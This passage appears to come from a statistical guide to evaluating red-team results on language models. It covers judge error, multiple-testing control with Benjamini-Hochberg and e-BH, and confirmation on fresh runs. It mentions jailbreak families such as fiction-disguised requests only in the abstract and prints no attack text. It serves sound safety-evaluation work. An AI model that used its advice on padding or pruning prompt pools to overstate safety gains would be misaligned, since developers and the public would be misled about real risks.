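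Changes in sampling settings are harder to spot. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 models repeatedly on 100 harmful requests under 49 settings. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while the success rates of others rose slightly from almost zero. So if the old and new versions ran at different temperatures, the average might show no difference while many individual prompts appeared to improve because of the temperature, and more runs would only make those improvements look more certain.

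Silent updates cause the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out proprietary models partly because companies often update or retire them without notice. If the judge is such a model, its labels from March and June may follow different standards. The best protection is to run both versions of the tested model during the same period, in random order and with recorded settings, then have one version of the judge label all the outputs together. If the old version of the tested model is no longer available, the tester can still have its stored outputs judged again.

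### Judge errors that differ between versions

A harmful rate, as defined earlier, is a rate of labels, and the tests above can be right about the labels when the labels are wrong about the harm. Let $s$ be the probability that an output really is harmful by the stated criterion. Let TPR (true positive rate) be the probability that the judge flags a harmful output, and FPR (false positive rate) the probability that it flags a safe one. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected success rate is then

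$$\text{TPR}\cdot s + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-s).$$

If both error rates are the same for the old and new versions, the judge makes a real improvement look smaller but can't create a false one. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a real fall of 0.4 appears as 0.24. But if the error rates differ between versions, a prompt can seem to improve when its true rate hasn't changed. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. If these were the old and new versions of one model, a tester with 200 runs on each would wrongly declare an improvement well over 80% of the time.

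Judges' error rates will probably differ after a safety intervention, because the intervention changes how the model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Random errors can differ too. *The Instability of Safety* found that one judge gave conflicting verdicts on 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from a Llama model, but on 3.61% of those from a Qwen model.

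In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They had eight automated judges from published work each assess the same 2,080 responses from Llama-2-7B and the later Llama-3-8B under two attacks. One researcher also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks by hand. By those labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on the older model and 5.0% on the newer one, a difference well within what chance could produce. The automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

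Two of the judges gave opposite results. With the HarmBench classifier, the success rate fell from 4.4% on the older model to 1.9% on the newer one, but with OpenAI's moderation tool it rose from 3.5% to 7.7%. Only the rise was still significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and it seems to be an error. Of the 34 responses from the newer model that the tool flagged but the human did not count as harmful, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depended on the cut-off. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

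These are small, old models, and the human labels come from one person, but the pattern of disagreement probably applies more widely. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 hand-labelled responses and accepted 10. The judges disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human had labelled harmful. A judge can therefore be right about nearly every output and still be unreliable on the few that determine whether a prompt improved.

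*A Coin Flip for Safety* is more pessimistic. It uses 6,642 human labels for outputs from four open models under five attacks, with part of the set balanced so that guessing would score 50%. On that part, the HarmBench judge scored as low as 45% on an 8B Llama model's answers to plain harmful requests and up to 58% on a 27B Gemma model's. These scores understate how often judges are right overall, because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had flagged, which left out the easy refusals. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A second judge is therefore a useful check, but agreement between two judges doesn't prove that either is correct.

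### Blind judging and human checks

The cheapest precaution is blind judging, where the judge sees the outputs in random order without knowing which version wrote them. It stops a person from favouring the new version, though it can't stop a judge from reacting to the new version's style. (Hiding the version labels from whoever selects the prompts is a separate precaution.)

Correcting for style requires some human labels. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, uses a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines many automated labels with a few human ones. In its simplest form the corrected rate is

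$$\text{judge's rate on all outputs} + (\text{human rate} - \text{judge's rate on the hand-labelled outputs}).$$

Suppose the judge flags 60% of 200 outputs before the intervention and 46% of 200 after it, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues. People label 30 random outputs from each version and find 15 harmful in each sample, while the judge flagged 18 in the first and 14 in the second. Correcting the judge's rates for these differences gives 0.50 before and 0.49 after, which reduces the estimated improvement from 14 percentage points to about 1.

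This step is necessary even when the judge agrees well with humans. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance (it is unrelated to the $\kappa$ in the conversion formula). In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives about 37% of the time in tests meant to limit them to 5%. On rating scales, the risk was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

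Arawjo also shows the problem on real data. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019). The trained human raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). Kappa was 0.66, which by convention counts as substantial agreement. After a correction based on human scores for 30 essays per topic, the p-value rose to 0.31. Across 300 random choices of those essays, the corrected test found a difference only 5% of the time.

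The correction works only if the hand-labelled outputs are a random sample and nobody used them to tune the judge. In a paired comparison, people have to label both outputs of each sampled pair. Arawjo's package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and he advises at least 30 per condition (here, per version).

The human labels also limit the precision. If $N$ is the number of outputs, $N_{\text{lab}}$ the number with human labels, and $\rho$ the correlation between judge and human, the evidence is worth about

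$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

human labels. With 30 human labels among 200 outputs and $\rho^2 = 0.4$, the lowest value that Arawjo thinks worth aiming for, this comes to about 45. The tester therefore has roughly the precision of 45 runs on each version, not 200. Checking all 200 prompts in the running example this way would take 12,000 human labels. Pooling the human checks across prompts would be cheaper, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every prompt, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy varied considerably from one request to another.

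### Near-duplicates and families of prompts

Red-teamers often keep several wordings of an attack that works. If an intervention blocks the underlying trick, ten wordings may improve together, and one fix can appear as ten entries in a list of improved prompts. Each of the ten p-values may be correct, since fresh runs give independent outputs, but the prompts are not ten separate pieces of evidence about attacks in general. If 40 prompts form four families of ten, and the changes within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as seven independent prompts, by the usual formula for clustered samples. Judge errors can also cluster, because a judge that misreads the new version's reply to one wording will probably misread its reply to the other nine.

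*The Instability of Safety* removed near-duplicates by dropping any prompt whose text was at least 90% similar to an earlier one. This catches small edits but misses paraphrases that share few words with the original. Grouping prompts by the trick used and the harm requested takes more judgement, so the red team should do it before seeing the results.

The tester can then treat each family of wordings as a single unit. For every pair of runs, the tester draws one wording at random from the family and runs it on both versions. The 1.5 and 0.5 rule works as before, except that the harmful rates in the proof are now averages over the family. The family gets one e-value and one line in the report, and because there are fewer units to check, each can get more human labels. However, a family's average harmful rate can fall a long way while one of its wordings still produces harmful responses as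 often as before, so a small p-value or large e-value for the family doesn't show that any particular wording improved.

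## Controlling errors over a list of prompts fixed in advance

A red team with a valid p-value or e-value for each prompt must still decide how strong the evidence has to be to report a prompt as improved. In the running example, up to 8 unchanged prompts on average pass the fixed cutoff of 0.05 used earlier. That may be tolerable if all 40 real improvements also pass, but if only two do, most of the reported prompts are unchanged. The procedures below set the cutoff according to how many prompts pass it. They all assume that the red team fixed the pool of prompts before seeing any results.

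### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced both the procedure and the FDR. The red team chooses a level α, the highest FDR it will accept, and then does the following with its $m$ p-values.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
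2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/m$.
3. Report the prompts with the $k$ smallest p-values. If there is no such $k$, report nothing.

Step 2 takes the largest $k$, so a prompt that misses the cutoff for its own rank is still reported if a prompt later in the ranking meets its cutoff.

Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons of patient outcomes. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth was for deaths in hospital. One simple method for keeping the probability of any false discovery below 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.05/15, or 0.0033, which only three comparisons meet. BH at 5% reports four, because 0.0095 is below 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133. At 10% it would have reported nine, so the level also has to be fixed in advance to prevent an analyst from raising it to get a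 longer list.

In the running example, suppose the red team runs each of the 200 prompts 30 times on each version, computes Fisher's one-sided p-values and applies BH at 10%. The cutoff for rank $k$ is then $k \times 0.1/200$. The results near the point where the list ends might look like this.

| Rank | Harmful outputs before and after (of 30) | p-value | Cutoff for that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
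| 35 | 15 and 6 | 0.0146 | 0.0175 |
| 36 | 11 and 3 | 0.0152 | 0.0180 |
| 37 | 12 and 4 | 0.0195 | 0.0185 |
| 38 | 9 and 2 | 0.0210 | 0.0190 |
| 39 | 7 and 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0195 |

If all the later p-values also exceed their cutoffs, BH reports 36 prompts. Suppose 33 of them really improved and three did not, which makes the FDP 8.3%. This is slightly unlucky, because with 30 runs on each version, BH typically reports about 37 prompts, one or two of which did not improve. With 20 runs, it typically reports about 26.

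### Why the FDR is at most 8%

Benjamini and Hochberg give a rough explanation. If the cutoff is $c$, at most $160c$ of the unchanged prompts pass on average. If $k$ prompts pass in total, the false share is at most about $160c/k$. BH sets $c$ at $k \times 0.1/200$, so the $k$ cancels and this limit becomes $160 \times 0.1/200$, or 8%.

The explanation is only rough because it treats the cutoff as fixed, when it really depends on the data. A slightly longer argument closes the gap. Take one unchanged prompt $i$, and let $K_i$ be the length that the list would have if this prompt's p-value were zero. BH reports the prompt exactly when $p_i \le K_i\alpha/m$, and the list then does have length $K_i$, so the prompt adds $1/K_i$ to the FDP. If the p-values are independent, $p_i$ has no connection with $K_i$, which depends only on the other prompts. The prompt's average contribution for a given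 $K_i$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{K_i}\,P\!\left(p_i \le \frac{K_i\alpha}{m}\right) \le \frac{1}{K_i}\cdot\frac{K_i\alpha}{m} = \frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

Adding this up over the $m_0$ unchanged prompts gives

$$\text{FDR} \le \frac{m_0}{m}\,\alpha = \frac{160}{200}\times 10\% = 8\%.$$

The red team doesn't know that $m_0$ is 160, so it can only guarantee an FDR of at most 10%. The true FDR in the example is lower still, at around 4%, because Fisher's p-values are conservative. Counts of harmful outputs can produce only certain p-values, and the p-value for an unchanged prompt with a harmful rate of 0.5 falls below a cutoff of 0.0185 only about 1% of the time.

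### When the results for different prompts are related

BH does not require independent p-values, because the same bound also holds under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (Barber and Samworth, 2025) informally describes PRDS as requiring that a higher p-value for a true null (here, an unchanged prompt) not go with lower p-values elsewhere. The p-values may therefore rise and fall together.

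Fresh, separate runs for every prompt normally give independent p-values, even if some of the prompts are near-duplicates. P-values can become dependent when comparisons share outputs. Suppose a developer compares three successive versions of a model, A to B and B to C, on every prompt and pools all the p-values. If the runs on B happen to contain few harmful outputs, the first step looks like an improvement and the second looks like a worsening. The two p-values therefore tend to move in opposite directions, which violates the condition. Using separate runs on B for each comparison would solve this. A judge that ranks outputs against one another and flags a fixed number of them can cause the same problem, because flagging one prompt's output leaves fewer flags for the rest.

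With no condition on the dependence at all, the bound on BH's FDR grows by the factor

$$\ell_m = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m,$$

which is about 5.9 for 200 prompts. In the running example, the guarantee weakens from 8% to 47%. Barber and Samworth note that the factor cannot be improved in general, because there is a known construction that attains it. The construction is artificial, and an evaluation with a few shared outputs is unlikely to come anywhere near 47%. But a red team that wants a guarantee without having to argue about dependence can use the correction that Benjamini and Yekutieli published in 2001, which is to run BH at level $\alpha/\ell_m$. For a 10% guarantee with 200 prompts, that means running BH at 1.7%. The cutoff at rank 20 falls from 0.01 to 0.0017.

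### The same idea with e-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, found a version of BH that needs no such correction. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{m}{k\alpha},$$

where $e_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest, and reports the $k$ prompts with the largest e-values. With 200 prompts and α at 10%, a list of 20 requires every e-value on it to be at least 100. A list of 40 requires 50, and a list of one requires 2,000.

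The proof takes two lines. Each false entry on a list of length $k$ adds $1/k$ to the FDP, and because its e-value is at least $m/(k\alpha)$, that $1/k$ is at most $\alpha e_i/m$. Summing over all the unchanged prompts, whether reported or not, gives

$$\text{FDP} \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} e_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{FDR} \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\,m_0.$$

The last step requires only that each of these e-values average at most 1. It holds however the e-values depend on each other, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

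The proof also bounds the FDR when the e-values are slightly wrong. If judge errors make the e-value of an unchanged prompt average 1.2 instead of 1, the FDR is at most 1.2 times the promised limit. Wang and Ramdas know of no equally simple result for BH.

The drawback is a shorter list. The table compares typical results for the running example, with 30 runs on each version and α at 10%. The e-values come from the simple bet described earlier, with factors of 1.5 and 0.5.

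| Procedure | Condition on dependence | Prompts reported, roughly | False entries on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | Independence or PRDS | 37 | Fewer than 2 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | None | 27 | Well under 1 |
| e-BH | None | 17 | Well under 1 |

With 20 runs on each version, e-BH with this bet would usually report nothing, since the typical e-value of an improved prompt is about 19. With 40 runs it would report about 34 prompts. A sharper bet would help, but e-BH has this problem more generally. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes it as conservative in practice, with an FDR often far below the target and a corresponding loss of real discoveries. When Madras and colleagues applied e-BH to the claims of their language-model agents, the FDR fell to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same number of queries. That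 drop is relative to no error control, so BH would have lost some true discoveries too.

BH is therefore the better choice for a red team with separate runs for every prompt. e-BH is more useful when results for different prompts depend on each other in complicated ways, or when the evidence is already in the form of e-values, for example because testers chose when to stop sampling each prompt.

Recent methods recover some of the loss. In *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) improve both e-BH and the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. The improved versions never report fewer discoveries than the originals and often report more, with the same guarantee. On one standard dataset of 4,289 p-values, the improved Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure made 275 discoveries at the 10% level, compared with 225 for the original. They also credit Goeman, a co-author,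 with a 2026 procedure that improves on BH.

### Publishing only part of the list

BH's guarantee applies to the whole list it produces. In the example above, that list has 36 entries, three of them false. Suppose the red-teamer decides to focus a safety report on biological weapons and publishes only the six entries on that topic. If the three false discoveries are among them, the published FDP is 50%, even though the red-teamer can truthfully report that all six passed BH at 10%.

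This can have a systematic cause, since an intervention may work well against some kinds of attack and not at all against others. Suppose that 60 of the 160 unchanged prompts are about biological weapons and that no prompt on this theme improved. With a cutoff of 0.018, each of the 60 has up to a 1.8% chance of getting onto the list, so the chance that at least one does is up to about two in three. If that happens, a section of the report on biological weapons would consist entirely of false discoveries, even if the full list met its target comfortably. Themed extracts are therefore least reliable for the themes where the intervention failed.

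Finner and Roters showed in 2001 that choosing a subset of the hypotheses reported by an FDR procedure can push the FDR above the target level, as Goeman and Solari (2011) note in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*. Adding hypotheses that the procedure did not report can do so too, but people are less wary of removing some, because a shorter list looks more cautious. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes a common case in bioinformatics, where researchers take the results that passed an FDR procedure and discard those with small estimated effects. It says that the FDR guarantee then no longer holds. It uses Finner and Roters's phrase for the general problem, "cheating with FDR", but stresses that people can do it unintentionally.

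A red team could easily do the same by running BH and then keeping only the prompts whose rate of harmful outputs fell by at least 50 percentage points, reasoning that these are the convincing ones. If every prompt had the same number of runs, this would mostly remove weak entries. But if some prompts had 10 runs and others 100, the largest apparent drops would tend to come from the prompts with 10, where chance has a larger effect, and the filter would discard well-measured improvements of moderate size.

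Some procedures do permit a choice of subset after the results are in, and they need a different kind of guarantee.

### Changing the pool

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) cutoff depends on how many prompts are tested and how many of them have small p-values, so the red team can also move it by changing the pool of prompts.

Suppose BH reports 33 of the 200 prompts at the 10% level, with a cutoff of 33 × 0.1/200, or 0.0165. The team then adds 100 prompts that are certain to improve, such as old jailbreaks that a new filter matches word for word, and their p-values are practically zero. BH now reports at least 133 of the 300 prompts, so the cutoff rises to at least 133 × 0.1/300, or 0.044. Prompts from the original 200 that narrowly missed the list are now on it, although the team has no new evidence about them.

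The FDR of the whole list is still within its limit. If all 40 real improvements pass and the unchanged prompts' p-values are spread evenly, the list has about 148 entries, 8 of them false, for an FDP of about 5%. However, readers learn nothing from the 100 easy prompts. The original 200 prompts contribute 48 entries, of which 8, or 17%, are false, the same result as testing each prompt at 5% with no correction. Adding more easy prompts pushes the cutoff toward its upper limit of α, here 10%, and the number of false entries then approaches 16, or 29% of the entries from the original pool.

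To see why, suppose there are two prompts, one that certainly improved and one that did not. A procedure that always reports the first, and reports the second whenever its p-value is at most 0.2, has an FDR of at most 10%. It wrongly reports the second prompt up to 20% of the time, but that error is only half of the list because the first prompt is always on it too.

Some other methods are far more sensitive to padding than BH. Simply Statistics (2015), a blog by three statisticians, gives an example using q-values. A result's q-value is roughly the lowest FDR level at which it would be reported, calculated here using an estimate of the share of true nulls in the data. Among mostly null results, a p-value of 0.8 gets a q-value above 0.99. Among a large number of very strong results, the same p-value gets a q-value of 0.0001, because the estimated share of true nulls drops almost to zero.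 The blog describes deliberate padding as cheating. At the 10% level, BH would never report a p-value of 0.8, whatever the other results were.

Padding can happen without intent to cheat. A developer may add a public collection of old jailbreaks to its test set for coverage, and most may be easy to block. If the team chose the collection before seeing any results, the guarantee for the whole list still holds, but a reader who cares about the hard prompts needs to know how many easy ones were tested with them. Running BH separately on the old and new attacks would address this, provided the team chose the split in advance and publishes both lists.

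Removing prompts from the pool can do more direct damage. Suppose the team looks at all 200 p-values, drops the 100 prompts with the largest ones as "uninformative", and runs BH at 10% on the rest. Each cutoff is now $k \times 0.1/100$, twice what it was. As long as BH at 20% on all 200 prompts would report only prompts among the 100 that remain, the two procedures give the same result. The bound on the FDR in the example then doubles from 8% to 16%, and even the guarantee for the whole list fails. Wang and Ramdas give a simple remedy for e-BH that works for any selection based on the e-values. The team has to reduce α in proportion to the share of prompts it kept, so after dropping half of them it runs e-BH at 5%, which restores the original thresholds.

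### Fixing the pool and publishing the whole output

Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the hypotheses are "known in advance", and their theorem applies to the full list that the procedure reports. A red team that relies on BH therefore has to fix the pool of prompts, the test for each prompt and the level α before seeing any results, and then publish the full list. If it plans to report on biological weapons separately, it should define that group of prompts beforehand, run BH within it, and publish the resulting list even if it is empty.

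The report should also give the size of the pool and the p-values of the prompts that did not make the list, so that anyone can repeat the sorting and check that the list ends where it should. The team can replace attack prompts that are too dangerous to print with code numbers and themes, since BH needs only the p-values. If the team recorded the numbering before the runs began, readers can tell from a missing code number that someone dropped a prompt. This doesn't work for an automated search that invents new prompts as it goes, because it has no fixed pool to publish.

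## Confirming the chosen prompts on fresh runs

A team whose pool of prompts keeps changing can choose prompts using one set of runs and test them on another. Red-teamers look at the first set and choose prompts however they like. They then freeze the list, generate new outputs from both versions for only the chosen prompts, test each prompt on those outputs, and report every one that passes.

In the running example, 58 prompts went from harmful to safe between one run before and one run after. About 40 of them had not really changed, and 18 had improved. The red team freezes this list, runs each prompt 20 more times on each version, and applies BH at 10% to the 58 new p-values. Typically, about 13 of the 18 real improvements pass. A false one also passes in roughly three evaluations out of ten. The FDP falls from 69% to a few per cent.

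The confirmation takes 2,320 new outputs on top of the 400 from the first look, whereas 20 runs per version for all 200 prompts would take 8,000. But the larger test would find about 25 of the 40 real improvements instead of 13. The first look missed 22 of the 40, and the confirmation can't find those because it reruns only the chosen prompts.

### Why the new p-values are valid

Let $D$ stand for everything the red team saw before it froze the list. The argument needs one assumption, which Madras and colleagues call memoryless sampling: given the prompt, a new output does not depend on any earlier prompts, outputs or hypotheses. A model that nobody updates between runs satisfies it. For a chosen prompt $i$ that did not improve, the new p-value $p_i$ then obeys

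$$P(p_i \le a \mid D) \le a \quad\text{for every } a.$$

The red team may have chosen the prompt because it had the largest drop, because its transcript read well, or because a search program suggested it. The reason for the choice doesn't affect the new outputs. With $D$ fixed, the chosen prompts are a list fixed in advance, so BH keeps the average FDP at or below 10% for every $D$, and therefore also on average over all $D$. In the example, the limit on the average FDP is 40/58 of 10%, or 6.9%.

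This is also why the team can now base its cutoffs on the shorter list. At rank 13 the cutoff is 13 × 0.1/58, or 0.022, compared with 0.0065 for a pool of 200. The team did not use the new p-values to decide which 142 prompts to drop. Reusing the old p-values for the remaining 58 would have broken the guarantee.

Statisticians call the general method sample splitting. *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1975 paper by Cox and compares it with selective inference, which tests the hypothesis on the original data and corrects for how the analyst chose it. Selective inference wastes less data, but the analyst has to specify the whole selection procedure in advance, which a red-teamer who reads transcripts and follows hunches can't do.

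### Dividing the budget

A stricter first look lets fewer unchanged prompts through and leaves more runs for each remaining prompt, but it also discards more real improvements. The table shows how the running example would turn out with about 8,000 outputs in total and BH at 10%.

| First look, runs per version | Rule for choosing | Prompts chosen | New runs per version | Real improvements confirmed (of 40) |
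|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Test everything | 200 | 20 | About 25 |
| 1 | Harmful, then safe | 58 | 65 | 18 |
| 5 | At least 1 fewer harmful output | 95 | 31 | About 33 |
| 10 | At least 2 fewer harmful outputs | 77 | 26 | About 33 |

The single-run screen does worst, because 65 new runs are far more than needed to confirm its 18 real improvements. The two looser screens do better than testing everything, and it hardly matters whether a quarter or half of the budget goes to the first look. Madras and colleagues also divided their agents' queries evenly between discovery and testing. The best division depends on the harmful rates, which the team doesn't know, so these figures are only a guide. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, found the same trade-off in a regression simulation. Using more of the data for selection made a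 real effect more likely to be selected, but less likely to then be detected in the remaining data.

This method suits language models unusually well because a red team can produce new outputs for as long as it has computing time and access to both versions. A medical researcher who splits 200 patients has only 100 left for the test. Human labels are harder to get, but the first stage can use a quick, unreliable automated judge instead, since its mistakes affect only which prompts get chosen. People can then label all 2,320 confirmation outputs in the example, rather than the 12,000 outputs needed to correct an automated judge on every prompt.

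### New outputs or new prompts

If the red team notices in its first look that nine of the chosen prompts disguise the request as fiction, it could confirm two different claims.

The first claim is that these nine prompts improved. Testing it requires new outputs from the same nine prompts. The result would not show whether a tenth story with the same trick also improved. If the developer trained the new version on those nine prompts, they may all have improved while newly written stories work as well as before.

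The second claim is that the intervention made fiction prompts in general less effective. To test this, the team needs new fiction prompts, say 100, each run once on each version. The result then applies to the average harmful rate over prompts from the same source, which could be a group of writers or a program with fixed instructions. The source should have no access to the new version's answers, or it may favour stories that the new version already blocks. A significant result would not show that any particular prompt among the original nine improved. Madras and colleagues make this distinction between failure cases, which are individual examples, and failure modes, which are patterns that predict what the model will do on new inputs.

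A team that splits its 200 prompts in half, instead of splitting the runs, can support only the second kind of claim. Dharamshi and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of the 50 American states. An analyst who uses some states to form a hypothesis can test it only on the others, so the test supports no conclusion about the states already used.

### How the confirmation can fail

The guarantee covers the complete list of prompts that pass, so publishing only some of them brings back the problem of themed extracts. There are also several less obvious ways to lose the guarantee.

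Confirming a chosen prompt requires new outputs for both "before" and "after". To save money, a team might keep the outputs from the first look as its "before" and generate only the "after". But a prompt chosen for drawing 16 harmful outputs in 20 may have a harmful rate of 0.5 and have drawn that many by chance. If the model had not changed, the prompt would then typically draw 10 in 20 on the new run, and Fisher's test comparing the two counts would give a p-value of 0.048.

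**Repeating the confirmation until it passes.** If the intervention did nothing, each confirmation at the 10% level still has up to a 10% chance of producing a list of false discoveries. A team that repeats the confirmation up to ten times and publishes the first non-empty list therefore has up to a 65% chance of publishing false discoveries. It can avoid this by multiplying each prompt's e-values across all the rounds, including those that produced an empty list, and applying e-BH to the products.

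**Tuning on the results.** A developer may see which prompts failed the confirmation and adjust the filter to catch them. The earlier results then apply only to the old filter, and the adjustment may have undone some of the confirmed improvements. New runs on the adjusted filter make claims about the individual prompts valid again, but the prompts can no longer serve as a sample of attacks in general, because the developer has fitted the filter to them. If the developer tries five filters and keeps the one with the best confirmation results, those results are subject to the winner's curse, like the scores on Chatbot Arena.

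Fresh runs correct for lucky results but not for a biased judge. A judge that mistakes the new version's style for safety will make the same mistake on them.

Outsiders can check for the first three only if the team pre-registered its plan and the frozen list.

### Using one held-out set many times

New outputs don't help when prompts are scarce. A developer might keep a sealed set of attack prompts and test many versions of an intervention on it. After the first few tests, the developer's choices depend on the sealed prompts, so the set is no longer new in the sense the proof requires.

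In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who reuses a held-out set. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so that nothing could predict the label better than chance. Half the points formed a training set and half a held-out set. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had used the held-out set only to check single attributes, but together those checks inflated the score.

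Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. The analyst can study the open set freely and asks Thresholdout questions whose answers are averages, such as the share of prompts that draw a harmful output from a candidate version. Thresholdout then does the following.

1. It computes the average on the open set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by no more than a threshold $T$, with random noise added to the comparison, it returns the open-set average. The analyst learns only that the two agree.
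3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget $B$.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it answers no more questions.

Suppose $T$ is 0.04 and a candidate has a harmful share of 12% on the open prompts and 14% on the sealed ones. Thresholdout will probably return 12%. If another candidate has 5% on the open prompts and 15% on the sealed ones, because the developer fitted it too closely to the open set, Thresholdout will return something like 15.6% and the budget will shrink by one.

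The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. It is added to provide differential privacy, a property from research on confidential data, which means that replacing any one held-out item barely changes the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't learn the quirks of particular items and fit the next candidate to them. Questions that confirm the open-set average don't use up the held-out set, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with the set's size, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

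The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth until the analyst has asked $B$ questions that overfit. With the constants in the proof, a sufficient number of held-out items for $m$ questions is

$$n = \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

For 100 questions, a budget of 10, 95% confidence and answers within 0.1, this comes to about 14 million items. If the analyst had fixed the 100 questions in advance, a standard bound would require about 415 items, and a new set of 415 for every question would take 41,500. The theorem shows how the required size grows, but it doesn't help a red team with 200 sealed prompts. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. In their simulation, milder settings with 10,000 held-out items were enough to prevent the overfitting. When they gave 20 of the attributes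 a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. These results are encouraging, but they come from one simulated analyst and are not a guarantee.

A second algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, is easier to use on a small scale. It gives only yes-or-no answers and stops after a fixed number of yeses. Suppose a developer asks up to 20 times whether a candidate does significantly better than the old version on the sealed prompts, and the algorithm stops answering after two yeses. The answers can form at most 211 sequences, so the probability of a false yes on the twentieth question is at most 211 times what it would be on a new set. Requiring a p-value below about 0.0002 instead of 0.05 makes up for this. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes another procedure for confirming hypotheses before publication, and claims that it covers a much more general class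 of hypotheses than the reusable holdout does.

All these methods keep conclusions about a whole set of prompts valid. For a claim about one prompt, generating new outputs is simpler and requires far less data.

### Splitting outputs that already exist

Sometimes new outputs can't be generated, for instance because the developer has retired the old version and only its results remain. *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes how to split the information within each observation instead. The analyst adds random noise to produce two parts that together recover the original, though neither reveals it alone. The analyst then uses one part to choose prompts and the other to test them.

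The simplest case is a measurement $X$ from a normal distribution with known variance. The analyst draws noise $Z$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance, and computes

$$f(X) = X + Z, \qquad g(X) = X - Z.$$

The two parts are independent, so $g(X)$ is a fair check even if $f(X)$ was high by chance. Multiplying the noise by a constant in the first part and dividing it by the same constant in the second shifts information from one part to the other.

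Neufeld and colleagues give an exact method for splitting a count of harmful outputs into two independent counts. If a prompt drew 10 harmful outputs in 20 runs, the analyst draws 10 outputs without replacement from a pool of 10 harmful and 10 safe ones. The harmful outputs in the draw form the first count, and the remaining harmful outputs form the second. This is the same as randomly assigning half the runs to each stage, so a team that has kept the individual labels gains nothing from it. An outsider who has only a published table of totals can use it, but testing on half the runs weakens the evidence. For example, if 10 of 20 before and 2 of 20 after split evenly, the second half has 5 of 10 and 1 of 10, and the p-value rises from 0.007 to 0.07.

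A single yes-or-no label can't be divided into two independent parts that both carry information, as Dharamshi and colleagues prove. Data fission can still use it by flipping the label with a known probability $q$, showing the result to whoever makes the choice, and testing on the original label. But the two are now related. For a prompt with harmful rate $h$,

$$P(\text{really harmful} \mid \text{shown as harmful}) = \frac{h(1-q)}{h(1-q) + (1-h)q},$$

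which is 0.8 if $h$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.2. A theme that looks good in the flipped labels will therefore tend to look good in the originals too, and the test has to allow for this. The original paper's example of a regression on yes-or-no outcomes did not. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, ran it on 2,000 simulated datasets in which none of the 50 candidate variables mattered, and it produced too many false positives. They corrected it by adding a known constant to the regression for each shown label. In a further simulation with three real effects, the corrected test declared irrelevant variables significant about 5% of the time after selection, as it should.

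Fission is most useful when a few observations contain most of the information. If only four stored transcripts concern nerve agents, randomly splitting the transcripts puts all four in the same half about one time in eight, whereas fission divides the information in each transcript between the two halves. In a simulation by Leiner and colleagues with 16 observations, one of them far more influential than the rest, fission found more of the real effects than ordinary splitting and gave narrower confidence intervals. The two methods performed about equally well with larger samples whose observations were more equally influential.

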